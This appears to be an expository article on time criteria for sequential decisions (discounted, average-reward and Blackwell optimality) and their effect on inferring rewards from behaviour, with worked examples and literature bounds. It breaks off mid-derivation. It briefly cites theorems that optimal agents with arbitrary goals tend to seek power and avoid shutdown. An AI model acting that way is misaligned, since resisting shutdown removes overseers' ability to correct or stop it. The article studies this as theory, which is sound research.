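# How discounting and long-run averaging change inferred goals and power-seeking

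## What are the discounted, average-reward and Blackwell-optimal criteria?

The theory of sequential decisions studies agents that choose repeatedly and collect a reward after each choice, such as a program that controls the temperature of a data centre or a manager who restocks a warehouse. Deciding which way of behaving is best requires a rule for ranking streams of rewards, called a time criterion. The discounted criterion shrinks rewards by a constant factor, the discount factor, for each step of delay and then adds them up. The average-reward criterion ranks behaviour by its long-run reward per step. Blackwell optimality, named after the statistician David Blackwell, requires behaviour that remains best under every discount factor close enough to 1.

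The same behaviour is often optimal under all three criteria. When it isn't, an agent with the same rewards should behave differently under different criteria, and an observer will infer different rewards from the same behaviour depending on the criterion they assume. The choice of criterion also matters for a group of theorems about whether agents with arbitrary goals tend to gather power and avoid shutdown.

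### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) described a system whose state we observe each day before choosing an action from a finite set. The current state and action alone determine the income we receive and the probability of moving to each possible next state. The reward function gives the income for each state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

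Some processes end, and *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) fits them into the same model by adding a terminal state that the system can never leave. Modellers usually represent a machine's shutdown this way, with a reward of 0 at every later step.

Here is a small example. An agent begins in a state called Start, where it has three actions. Action Q (quick) pays 10 and leads to a state called Low. Action S (slow) pays 0 and leads to a state called High. Action W (wasteful) pays −5 and also leads to High. Low pays 1 at every step for ever and High pays 2. Neither can be left, so both are terminal states, although unlike shutdown they go on paying. The only choice comes at Start, which means there are exactly three policies, with these streams of rewards:

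- Q: 10, 1, 1, 1, …
- S: 0, 2, 2, 2, …
- W: −5, 2, 2, 2, …

S is better than W because it gives 5 more reward at the first step and the same reward afterwards. The choice between Q and S depends on how much later rewards count, since Q gives 10 more at the first step but 1 less at every later step.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer sees an agent's policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The observer must assume a time criterion to do this, because an agent that picks Q could be impatient and have the rewards above, or be patient and prefer Low to High.

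### Discounted value

Let r₀, r₁, r₂, … be the rewards under some policy. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted value of the policy from a given state is the expected sum

V(γ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ].

A policy is optimal at γ if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

The series γ + γ² + γ³ + … sums to γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9. Q is then worth 10 + 9 = 19, S is worth 0 + 2 × 9 = 18, and W is worth −5 + 18 = 13, so Q is narrowly the best. If γ rises to 0.99 while the rewards and environment stay the same, the series sums to 99, so Q is worth 109 and S is worth 198. S is worth more than Q whenever γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909.

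### Gain and bias

The average-reward criterion has no γ in it. It ranks policies by their gain, the long-run average reward per step:

gain = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T−1₎ ].

Q has a gain of 1. S and W both have a gain of 2, so they tie for first place.

The gain can also be written in terms of the share of time an agent following a policy spends in each state over the long run. These shares make up the policy's recurrent state distribution. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) defines the gain as the average reward across states, weighted by these shares. Under S and W, the share of High is 1 and the share of Start is 0, so rewards in Start don't affect the gain. W would still tie with S even if it lost five million at the first step.

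What the gain leaves out, the bias picks up. It is the total by which the rewards exceed or fall short of the gain:

bias = E[ (r₀ − gain) + (r₁ − gain) + (r₂ − gain) + … ].

For Q the first term is 10 − 1 = 9 and all later terms are 0, so the bias is 9. For S it is 0 − 2 = −2, and for W it is −5 − 2 = −7. One can read the −2 as what S has lost compared with an agent that had been drawing 2 per step from the very beginning. (When rewards move in a cycle the running total may never settle. The stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … has a gain of 1 and running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …; the usual definition then takes the average of the running totals, here ½.)

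A high bias does not by itself make a policy good. Q has by far the highest bias of the three policies but the lowest gain. Bias is useful for comparing policies with equal gains because of how gain and bias relate to discounted value.

### How the three criteria fit together

For any fixed policy in a finite MDP,

V(γ) = gain/(1−γ) + bias + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

The formula comes from splitting every reward into the gain and a remainder. Receiving the gain at every step gives a discounted total of gain/(1−γ). The discounted sum of the remainders approaches the bias as γ approaches 1, because the weight on each remainder approaches 1. MIT's *Relationship between Discounted and Average-Cost Problems* (2004), a lecture note that uses costs instead of rewards, gives the full argument with matrices. The discounted value multiplied by 1−γ is a ratio of two polynomials in γ and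 stays bounded as γ approaches 1. It therefore has a limit at γ = 1, which is the gain, and a Taylor expansion around that point, in which the coefficient of 1−γ is the bias.

The formula is exact in the example because there are no vanishing terms. Q is worth 1/(1−γ) + 9, S is worth 2/(1−γ) − 2, and W is worth 2/(1−γ) − 7.

| Policy | Gain | Bias | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
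|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 109 |
| S | 2 | −2 | 2 | 18 | 198 |
| W | 2 | −7 | −3 | 13 | 193 |

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ from some threshold below 1 up to 1. S is Blackwell-optimal because it is optimal at every γ from 10/11 upwards. Q and W are not. W's discounted return is 5 lower than S's at every discount factor, so no discounting agent would choose W, even though it is optimal on average reward.

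The expansion explains how Blackwell optimality ranks policies in general. Take two policies and subtract one value from the other. The difference is

(difference in gain)/(1−γ) + (difference in bias) + vanishing terms.

If the gains differ, the first part grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and eventually outweighs the other terms. This is why S overtakes Q even though S's bias is 11 lower. If the gains are equal, the first part is zero and the comparison depends on the bias, as it does between S and W. If the biases are equal too, it depends on the vanishing terms, starting with the one that vanishes most slowly.

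Two policies can tie on both gain and bias. Suppose one policy collects 2 and then enters a terminal state that gives a reward of 0 forever, while another collects 1, then 1 again, and then enters the same terminal state. Both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2. Their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ, so the first policy is ahead by 1 − γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1 but is positive at every γ below 1. Only the first policy is therefore Blackwell-optimal. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, give a recipe for the finer terms that separate such policies. The next term after the bias is the sum of the biases of the states that the policy passes through, with the sign changed. Under the first policy, the agent passes only through Start, which has a bias of 2, so the term is −2. Under the second, it passes through Start, with a bias of 2, and a middle state, with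 a bias of 1, so the term is −3. A reward that arrives later is counted in the biases of more states, so delay lowers this term.

Blackwell's 1962 paper contained the expansion as far as the bias. In 1969 Arthur Veinott turned the dictionary ordering into a family of criteria, which Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) set out in modern notation in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. A policy is n-discount optimal if, against every rival and from every state, its lead in discounted value divided by (1−γ)ⁿ has a limit of at least 0 as γ approaches 1. For n = −1, the lead is multiplied by 1−γ, so only the gain matters in the limit. For n = 0 the bias also counts, and each further n adds one more term. Sladký (1974), in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, notes that Blackwell called the n = 0 case "nearly optimal" and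 kept "optimal" for policies that meet the criterion at every n. Veinott also showed that in an MDP with N states, a policy that meets the criterion at n = N meets it at every higher n, so only finitely many terms need to be compared.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, because it must maximize gain before anything else. The converse is false, and W is a counterexample.

### Does a Blackwell-optimal policy always exist?

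Every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. This isn't obvious, because one could imagine that which of two policies is better keeps switching as γ approaches 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, retrace the standard proof that the optimal policy cannot keep changing as γ approaches 1. For a fixed policy, the discounted values of the states solve a set of linear equations with γ in the coefficients, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so these differences change sign at only finitely many values of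 γ below 1. Whichever policy is optimal just past the last of these values stays optimal as γ rises toward 1. Brown University's lecture note *Blackwell Optimality* reaches the same result by contradiction: if no policy stayed optimal as γ approached 1, two policies' values would have to cross infinitely often.

In the example, S passes Q at 10/11 and W passes Q at 15/16, while S and W never cross. The proof shows that every finite MDP has a last crossing, but not how close to 1 it is, which depends on the MDP.

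Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, note that a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist when the set of states is countably infinite, unless one adds further assumptions about how the process mixes. An environment that Lattimore and Hutter (2011) built for a different purpose, in *Time Consistent Discounting*, provides a counterexample. An agent walks along an endless corridor and may leave at any point for a single prize. The prize is 1/2 if it leaves at once, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on, always below 1. With discount factor γ, leaving after t steps is worth γᵗ(t+1)/(t+2). It is best to leave after 2 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 30 steps at γ = 0.999. The best time to leave gets later without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for all discount factors near 1.

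### The case for discounting

The oldest reason for discounting is that it keeps totals finite. The undiscounted totals of Q, S and W are all infinite, so we cannot rank them by total reward. If no reward exceeds R in size, a discounted sum never exceeds R/(1−γ) in size, so any two policies have finite values to compare.

Constant discounting also keeps an agent's plans stable. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. An agent with a constant daily discount factor γ cannot reverse its preference this way. It prefers the later $110 exactly when γ is above 10/11, whether the earlier payment is 30 days away or due today. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, notes that under constant, or exponential, discounting the relative weight of two rewards k steps apart is always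 γ to the power k, regardless of the date, and uses this property to distinguish the exponential family. Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that no other discount function keeps plans stable, provided the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is.

Suppose instead that an agent in the corridor gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and none to anything later. At the entrance it can take a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 one step later, so it walks on, planning to leave at the next step. There it can take 2/3 now or 3/4 one step later, so it walks on again. Lattimore and Hutter observe that it will postpone leaving forever and collect nothing. They add that such failures seem rare in game-playing programs, which often look a fixed number of moves ahead, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

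The consistency argument supports an exponential form for discounting, but it doesn't determine γ. It doesn't even require γ to be below 1, since weighting every step equally is also consistent. The need for the sum of rewards to be finite rules out γ = 1.

Sometimes the discount factor γ reflects a feature of the problem itself. If the process has a fixed chance of 1−γ of ending after each step, whatever the agent does, then the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted value, as Dewanto and Gallagher explain. With a 10% chance of ending after each step, an agent that picks Q can expect to collect a total of 19. An interest rate of (1−γ)/γ has the same effect on money. When the problem has no such feature, Dewanto and Gallagher call the discount factor artificial, because it is part of the solution method rather than the problem. Artificial discounting can still help with computation.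 A common way to compute optimal values is to start from a guess and correct it repeatedly. With discounting, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a guarantee that is lost without discounting. But this computational benefit is no reason to think that an agent's goals are discounted.

Pitis tried to derive a fixed discount factor from seven axioms of rationality, including consistency over time and a mild form of impatience. But the axioms allow the discount factor to vary with the state and the action, and even to exceed 1 in places, as long as there is discounting in the long run. Pitis remarks that no study had directly justified the MDP with fixed γ from axioms as a general model of rational preference.

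### The case for averaging

The usual objection to discounting is that γ is arbitrary yet determines the outcome, as in the flip between Q and S. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly returns to a fork, where the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and the right branch gives 2 after five steps. The agent goes left if γ is low and right if it is high. They conclude that, for the common learning algorithms, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved". In tasks that go on indefinitely, any fixed γ also gives almost no weight to what happens far enough ahead. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) makes this its main objection, arguing that discounting favours short-term gains in systems whose purpose is long-term performance.

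Naik and colleagues go further and argue that discounted reinforcement learning is literally not an optimization problem. A policy is optimal under discounting only if it is best from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can represent every possible policy. But in large problems the agent has to choose from a restricted set, and one policy may do better from some states while another does better from others. The definition then doesn't identify a best policy. Under mild conditions that make the starting state irrelevant, the gain is a single number for each policy, so there is always a best policy among those available.

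Discounted values can be combined into a single number by weighting each state by how likely the agent is to start in it. Naik and colleagues reject this because a long-lived agent may never see its starting states again, and they see no reason to treat those states specially. If each state is instead weighted by the time the policy spends in it, the weighted average equals gain/(1−γ) for every γ, so policies are ranked by gain. In the example, all the weight falls on High under both S and W, and each is worth 2/(1−γ) from there.

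The argument is sound if we reject starting states, but rejecting them is a judgement about what matters. Someone who will actually begin in Start, and gain the 10 or lose the 5, has reason to care about the first step. The average return is too coarse for that person because, as Grand-Clément and Petrik point out, it leaves out any reward collected in finite time.

The defect is worst when the process ends. If every policy eventually reaches a terminal state where the reward is 0, then every policy has a gain of 0 and is optimal under the average-reward criterion, however much reward it collects before then. Models of shutdown often have this form.

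### The case for Blackwell optimality

Blackwell optimality largely resolves both complaints. It requires no choice of γ, and it gives the far future priority while still using early rewards to break ties. In a process that ends in a zero-reward terminal state, the gain is always 0, the bias is the expected total reward, and the next term penalises delay.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this ordering to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The paper rewards correct answers and discounts the reward by the length of the reasoning. A Blackwell-optimal policy then maximises the chance of success first, and uses shorter reasoning only to break ties. With a fixed γ, the optimal policy may accept a lower chance of success in exchange for shorter reasoning.

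The drawback is that exact ties matter a great deal, and a tiny change in the rewards can break them. Suppose that S and W lead to separate states, and that the one behind W gives a reward of 2 + θ per step, with θ tiny and unknown. If θ is zero or negative, S is the Blackwell-optimal choice. If θ is positive, however small, W is Blackwell-optimal, even though it gives up a reward of 5 at the start. Boone and Tuynman open their paper with an example like this and ask what a learner could do if it sees only noisy samples of the rewards. No amount of data can establish that θ is exactly zero. They construct an algorithm that treats near-ties as ties and whose chance of recommending the wrong policy goes to zero over time. At an exact tie, such as when θ is zero, the algorithm can never stop and certify that its current recommendation is right.

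## How close to 1 must the discount factor be before discounting stops mattering?

In the example of Q, S and W, any agent with a discount factor γ above 10/11 picks S, and raising γ further doesn't change that choice. Every finite MDP has such a threshold. Its distance from 1 depends on the rewards and on how the states are connected.

### How often the optimal policy changes

The ranking of any two policies changes at only finitely many values of the discount factor γ. As Pitera and Stettner note, the range of γ from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

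An agent that becomes more patient can return to a choice it had dropped. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an MDP in which Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and then nothing, while Action 2 gives 0, then 6, then −8, then nothing. Action 2 is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when the discount factor γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, so Action 1 is best for both very impatient agents and patient ones. With a longer stream of rewards, Grand-Clément and Petrik can make the best action switch at any discount factors they choose. Six states are enough for four switches, for instance at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

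Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, call a change in the set of optimal policies an optimal policy shift. They attach rewards to states and describe each policy by its visit distribution, the discounted number of visits it makes to each state. In a deterministic MDP with |S| states, two visit distributions from the same starting state can switch order by value at most 2|S|−2 times as γ changes (Lemma 11 in the paper's 2020 version). A deterministic policy follows a path and then repeats a cycle forever, so the difference between two policies' values is a fraction whose numerator is a polynomial in γ with degree at most 2|S|−1. The numerator therefore has at most 2|S|−1 roots. One is at γ = 0, where only the shared starting state counts, which leaves at most 2|S|−2 others where the order can switch.

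Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that MDPs with random transitions have at most 2|S|−1 switches and conjectures that the true maximum is |S|−1. For six states the conjectured maximum is 5, close to the four switches in Grand-Clément and Petrik's construction, although they attach rewards to actions.

All of this assumes an agent that maximises expected reward. Pitera and Stettner explain why the counting argument fails for an agent that also cares about risk. Discounting makes later rewards count for less, so the agent's attitude to risk matters less over time, and its best action in a given state can depend on the date. There are infinitely many date-dependent policies, so we can no longer compare a finite list.

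### When the optimal policy can change at all

In some environments, no reward function makes the discount factor matter. Theorem 10 of the 2020 version says exactly which deterministic environments these are. Some reward function makes the optimal action at a state s₀ depend on γ if and only if there are states A, B and C such that:

- the agent can move from s₀ to A or to B;
- it can move from B to C in one step, but not from A to C;
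- either it cannot move directly from s₀ to C, or from A it can neither stay put nor move to B in one step.

Turner and colleagues summarise this as the ability to make the agent choose between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one. Suppose the agent can't move directly from s₀ to C, and the reward is 0.1 at A, 1 at C and 0 everywhere else. A very impatient agent goes to A, while a more patient one goes through B to reach C sooner. According to the thesis's calculation, the agent switches to B by γ ≈ 0.115, even if A offers the best later opportunities that the condition allows.

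The last part of the condition rules out cases where the agent could skip the delay. Suppose it can move directly from s₀ to C, and can also stay in A forever. If A gives more reward than B, and going through B to C is still at least as good as staying in A, then what follows C must be valuable enough that going straight to C is better still. The route through B therefore never becomes optimal.

According to the thesis, most deterministic environments meet the condition. A fork into two terminal states does not, because when rewards are on states, the agent goes to the one with the higher reward at every γ. The choice between Q and S is an exception only because its reward of 10 is attached to an action. Putting that 10 on a state requires adding a state between Start and Low, and the enlarged environment meets the condition.

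Even where shifts are possible, many reward functions never produce one. If a deterministic environment has a reward in just one state, the agent takes the shortest route there at every γ. When outcomes involve chance, the best route to a single rewarded state can depend on γ. Suppose a gamble reaches that state immediately with probability 1/2 and otherwise never, while a safe route takes one step longer. The agent does better to gamble when γ is below 1/2 and to take the safe route when γ is above it. The thesis leaves open the general condition for environments with chance.

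### Larger prizes require more patience

Suppose an agent can take a prize of x now, or give it up and receive one extra unit at every step from the next step on. The extra units are worth γ/(1−γ). Waiting is better when

γ/(1−γ) > x, which is the same as γ > x/(1+x).

For x = 10, the threshold is 10/11, as with Q and S. It rises to about 0.999 for x = 1000 and about 0.999999 for x = 1,000,000. An agent with γ = 0.99 will give up a permanent extra unit of reward per step for any one-off prize above 99.

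So no single γ below 1 makes the agent patient enough for every reward function. For any such γ, the agent will take a prize larger than γ/(1−γ). Limiting the size of rewards doesn't help, because only the ratio of the prize to the extra reward per step matters. A prize of 1 against an extra 0.001 per step has the same threshold as 1000 against 1. Turner and colleagues give an example that amounts to a choice between a reward of r now and a reward of 1 a step later. The agent waits only if γ is above r, so it is still too impatient whenever r is between γ and 1.

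Such reward functions become rare as γ rises. If we draw r uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls between γ and 1 is 1−γ, or 1% at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues say that when γ is close enough to 1, the agent has reached its Blackwell-optimal policies for most but not all reward functions.

A single γ below 1 can be close enough to 1 for every problem in a finite list. Each problem has a threshold below 1, so the largest of these thresholds is also below 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses this argument for a finite set of reasoning problems that each end after a limited number of steps.

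### The Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor of an MDP as the smallest value above which the optimal policies are always exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. For Q, S and W it is 10/11.

The classical definition of Blackwell optimality instead gives each policy its own threshold, the value of γ from which that policy stays optimal. Other policies can still tie with it above that value. Grand-Clément and Petrik show this by adding an Action 3 to their example, which pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9, then nothing. It is worth less than 1 at every γ except 3/4, where it is worth 1. Action 1 is the only Blackwell-optimal choice and stays optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4, a program that solves the discounted problem could return Action 3, since it is tied for best. The classical threshold for Action 1 is therefore 1/2, while the Blackwell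 discount factor is 3/4.

These ties occur only at isolated values of γ. At 0.74 or 0.76 the program would correctly return Action 1. The Blackwell discount factor is useful because any policy that is optimal at a discount factor above it is also Blackwell-optimal, and therefore average-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier papers often assumed the classical threshold gave the same guarantee.

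An upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor is enough to turn average-reward and Blackwell problems into ordinary discounted ones, because any standard method can then be run with γ at or above that bound. The existing methods for finding Blackwell-optimal policies were much harder to use. One works with linear programs whose entries are power series, and another solves 3(|S|+1) linear programs in sequence. Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of either. Earlier reductions from average to discounted problems needed extra assumptions, such as deterministic transitions.

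### How the bound depends on size and precision

To get an upper bound, Grand-Clément and Petrik assume that all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m. A larger m means more precise numbers. Any γ at which two policies cross is then a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and 1 is a root of the same polynomial. Two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together. The smallest possible distance depends on the degree, here 2|S|−1, and on the size of the coefficients. If r is the largest numerator of any reward in absolute value, the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

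η = 1 / (2 × N^(N/2+2) × (L+1)^N), with N = 2|S|−1 and L = 2|S| × r × m^(2|S|) × 4^|S|.

Precision matters because, with a denominator of m, the extra reward for waiting can be as small as 1/m per step. Waiting for 1/m per step is better than taking a one-time prize of x only if the discount factor exceeds mx/(1+mx), which approaches 1 as m grows.

The bound can be extremely loose. The MDP containing Q, S and W has three states, whole-number rewards and a largest reward of 10, which gives an η of about 4 × 10⁻²². The true threshold is 10/11. Such a γ takes only a moderate number of digits to write, and linear programming can still solve the problem in polynomial time. The guarantees for simpler methods, such as repeatedly improving a policy, worsen in proportion to 1/(1−γ) or faster, so they are useless here.

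In October 2026, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, greatly improved the bound. They work with the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which turns the threshold x/(1+x) into 1/x. Take an MDP with n states, whole-number rewards no larger than W in absolute value, and transition probabilities with common denominator M. At the Blackwell threshold,

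1/ρ ≤ 4 × W × M^(n−1) × C,

where C is the largest number of ways to choose a subset of fixed size from n+1 items. For Q, S and W this gives 4 × 10 × 1 × 6 = 240, so γ = 240/241, or about 0.996, is high enough.

The improvement comes mainly from comparing fewer pairs of policies. Earlier proofs compared every pair, but Allamigeon and colleagues show that comparing policies that differ in a single state is enough. This lowers the degree of the polynomials from 2n−1 to n−1 and makes their coefficients much smaller. The result also covers two-player, turn-based games in which one player tries to minimise what the other maximises.

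They also bound the thresholds for average optimality and for Veinott's criteria between average and Blackwell optimality. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, gave the first bounds for the intermediate criteria, but with random transitions those bounds held only if each policy eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts. The new paper removes that restriction. It also repairs a bound in the 2025 paper that relied on a published theorem about algebraic numbers with a necessary condition missing.

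A much lower γ is often enough for an agent that only needs the best long-run average. For deterministic MDPs, the bound on 1/ρ for average optimality grows like Wn³, as Zwick and Paterson showed in 1996. With 100 states and rewards up to 10, the new formula gives about 7 million, while the general formula for Blackwell optimality gives about 10³¹. Allamigeon and colleagues give smaller Blackwell bounds for large deterministic MDPs, but these still grow faster than any fixed power of n.

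### Worst cases and typical problems

An upper bound gives a γ that is certainly high enough, but it doesn't show that any MDP needs a γ that high. To show that some do, Allamigeon and colleagues construct an MDP that works like a ladder. The agent can stay at the bottom for a reward of 0, or try to climb and receive a negative reward for each attempt. Each rung succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever. With ten rungs, M = 10 and a reward of −1 per attempt, the agent needs about ten billion attempts on average to reach the top, so climbing is worthwhile only if γ is within about 10⁻¹⁰ of 1.

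The ladder matches the upper bound in its dependence on M, so for MDPs with random transitions that dependence can't be improved much. The deterministic case is less settled. For rewards of fixed size, log(1/ρ) can be as large as a multiple of (n log n)^(1/3), while the best known upper bound is a multiple of √n × log n.

One way to study how common hard cases are is to let an adversary choose the rewards and then add a little random noise. Loff and Skomra (2024), in *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games*, do this for deterministic games, including MDPs, which are one-player games. They bound the Blackwell threshold with high probability and give an algorithm that then usually runs in polynomial time. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) continues this work with an adversary who also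 chooses the graph and the discount factor before the noise is added.

Noise helps because many hard cases depend on near-ties. If waiting brings an extra g per step instead of 1, the threshold is x/(x+g), which is very close to 1 only when g is tiny compared with x. Random noise makes a tiny g unlikely. But this reasoning is of little use for problems whose designers have set many rewards to exactly the same value without adding noise.

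It also doesn't carry over to problems with random transitions. The ladder is hard because the climb rarely succeeds, and small changes to the rewards barely affect its threshold. Loff and Skomra cite a related result by Christ and Yannakakis that Howard's policy iteration needs exponentially many rounds on some MDPs with random transitions, even after small changes to the rewards. Howard's policy iteration is a standard method that repeatedly switches every state to the action that looks best under the current policy. The result is about the running time of this one method, so it doesn't tell us how high γ must be in practice.

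## Which goals can explain the same behaviour under each criterion?

An observer can also use the trade-off between a prize now and a stream of rewards later to infer rewards from behaviour. Suppose an agent can choose either a prize of x now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and y at every later step. The observer knows neither x nor y, and sees the agent choose the stream.

If the observer assumes that the agent discounts at γ = 0.9, the stream is worth 9y, so x is at most 9y. At γ = 0.99, the stream is worth 99y, so x is at most 99y. Under average reward, the stream has a gain of y and the prize has a gain of 0, so the observer can infer that y is not negative but learns nothing about x.

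A Blackwell-optimal agent chooses the same way unless y is 0. The gains are then equal, so the agent compares the biases, which are x for the prize and 0 for the stream.

| Observer's assumption | If the agent takes the stream | If the agent takes the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | x ≤ 9y | x ≥ 9y |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | x ≤ 99y | x ≥ 99y |
| Average reward | y ≥ 0 | y ≤ 0 |
| Blackwell optimality | y > 0, or y = 0 and x ≤ 0 | y < 0, or y = 0 and x ≥ 0 |

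The average-reward and Blackwell readings differ only when y is 0, but the discounted readings differ from both over a wide range of values. After seeing the agent take the stream, an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 rules out x = 50 and y = 1, which all the other observers allow. The same observer has to allow x = −10 and y = −1, since the agent might accept a permanent loss of 1 per step to avoid a single loss of 10. An observer who assumes averaging or Blackwell optimality rules out those values.

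Some ambiguity exists under every criterion. If x and y are both 0, either choice is optimal, and doubling both numbers never changes the choice. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes more generally that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, and that multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviours are optimal.

### Potential shaping

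With more than one choice to observe, a subtler ambiguity appears. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can add a certain kind of reward to any MDP without changing its optimal policies. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward for every step. This is potential shaping. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short proof. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the added rewards is

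[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the next bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Take the example of Q, S and W at γ = 0.9, and give High a potential of 10 and the other states a potential of 0. Actions S and W lead into High, so each now pays 9 more. Each later step in High pays 9 − 10 = −1 more, so High pays 1 per step instead of 2. The new streams are:

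- Q: 10, 1, 1, 1, …
- S: 9, 1, 1, 1, …
- W: 4, 1, 1, 1, …

At γ = 0.9 they are worth 19, 18 and 13, as before. The original rewards give the agent twice as much per step in High as in Low, while the shaped rewards give it the same per step in both, plus a bonus for entering High. An observer who is certain that γ is 0.9 cannot tell which of the two reward functions the agent has, however long they watch.

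Processes that end need an extra condition. If the shaping rewards stop when the process reaches a terminal state at step T, the sum keeps a leftover term, γ to the power T times the potential of that state. The leftover depends on when and where the process ends, so it can change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to set the potential to 0 at every terminal state. (Low and High don't need this, because they go on paying the shaped reward forever.)

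Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) shows further that for any other addition, there is some original reward and some set of transition probabilities for which the old and new rewards share no optimal policy. But an observer usually watches an agent in one environment, where many other changes may also preserve the optimal policies.

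### What a discounting agent reveals

How much remains undetermined about the reward function depends on the observer's behavioural model, which is the assumed way a reward function produces a policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives this remaining ambiguity for several behavioural models, with the discount factor γ fixed and unlimited data.

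An agent that always acts optimally reveals which actions are best, but not by how much. One can choose any value for each state, set the rewards of the best actions to match those values, and make the other actions worse by any amount. If the agent picks Q over S, for example, S could be worth 18 or −18,000. An observer who sees only the agent's path learns even less, because the path doesn't show what the agent would do in states it never enters.

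A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent at Start picks Q about 73% of the time, S about 27% and W about 0.2%. An observer who knows β can use the ratios between these probabilities to work out that Q is worth 1 more than S and 6 more than W.

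The observer still doesn't know the value of the state itself. Let A(s, a) be the value of action a minus the value of the best action in state s, which the probabilities reveal. For any choice of state values V, the reward

R(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(next state)]

produces the same behaviour. Lowering V(s) by Φ(s) in every state changes this reward by γE[Φ(next state)] − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other freedom. When an action can lead to several states, one can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the action's expected reward stays the same.

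Economists had already found the same limit in models of repeated choice. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, at a fixed discount factor, choice probabilities determine the reward only up to a potential on states, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

Asking the agent to compare fragments of behaviour can remove this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that if the fragments include single steps and the agent makes Boltzmann-type errors, its answers determine the reward of every possible transition.

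### Shaping at one discount factor and optimising at another

The cancellation in the proof only works if the γ in the shaping formula is the one the agent uses to discount. Suppose someone shapes a reward at γ₁ and an agent then optimises it at γ₂. The added reward splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(next) − Φ(present) = [γ₂Φ(next) − Φ(present)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(next).

The part in square brackets is potential shaping at γ₂, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The rest is an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(next state) at every step.

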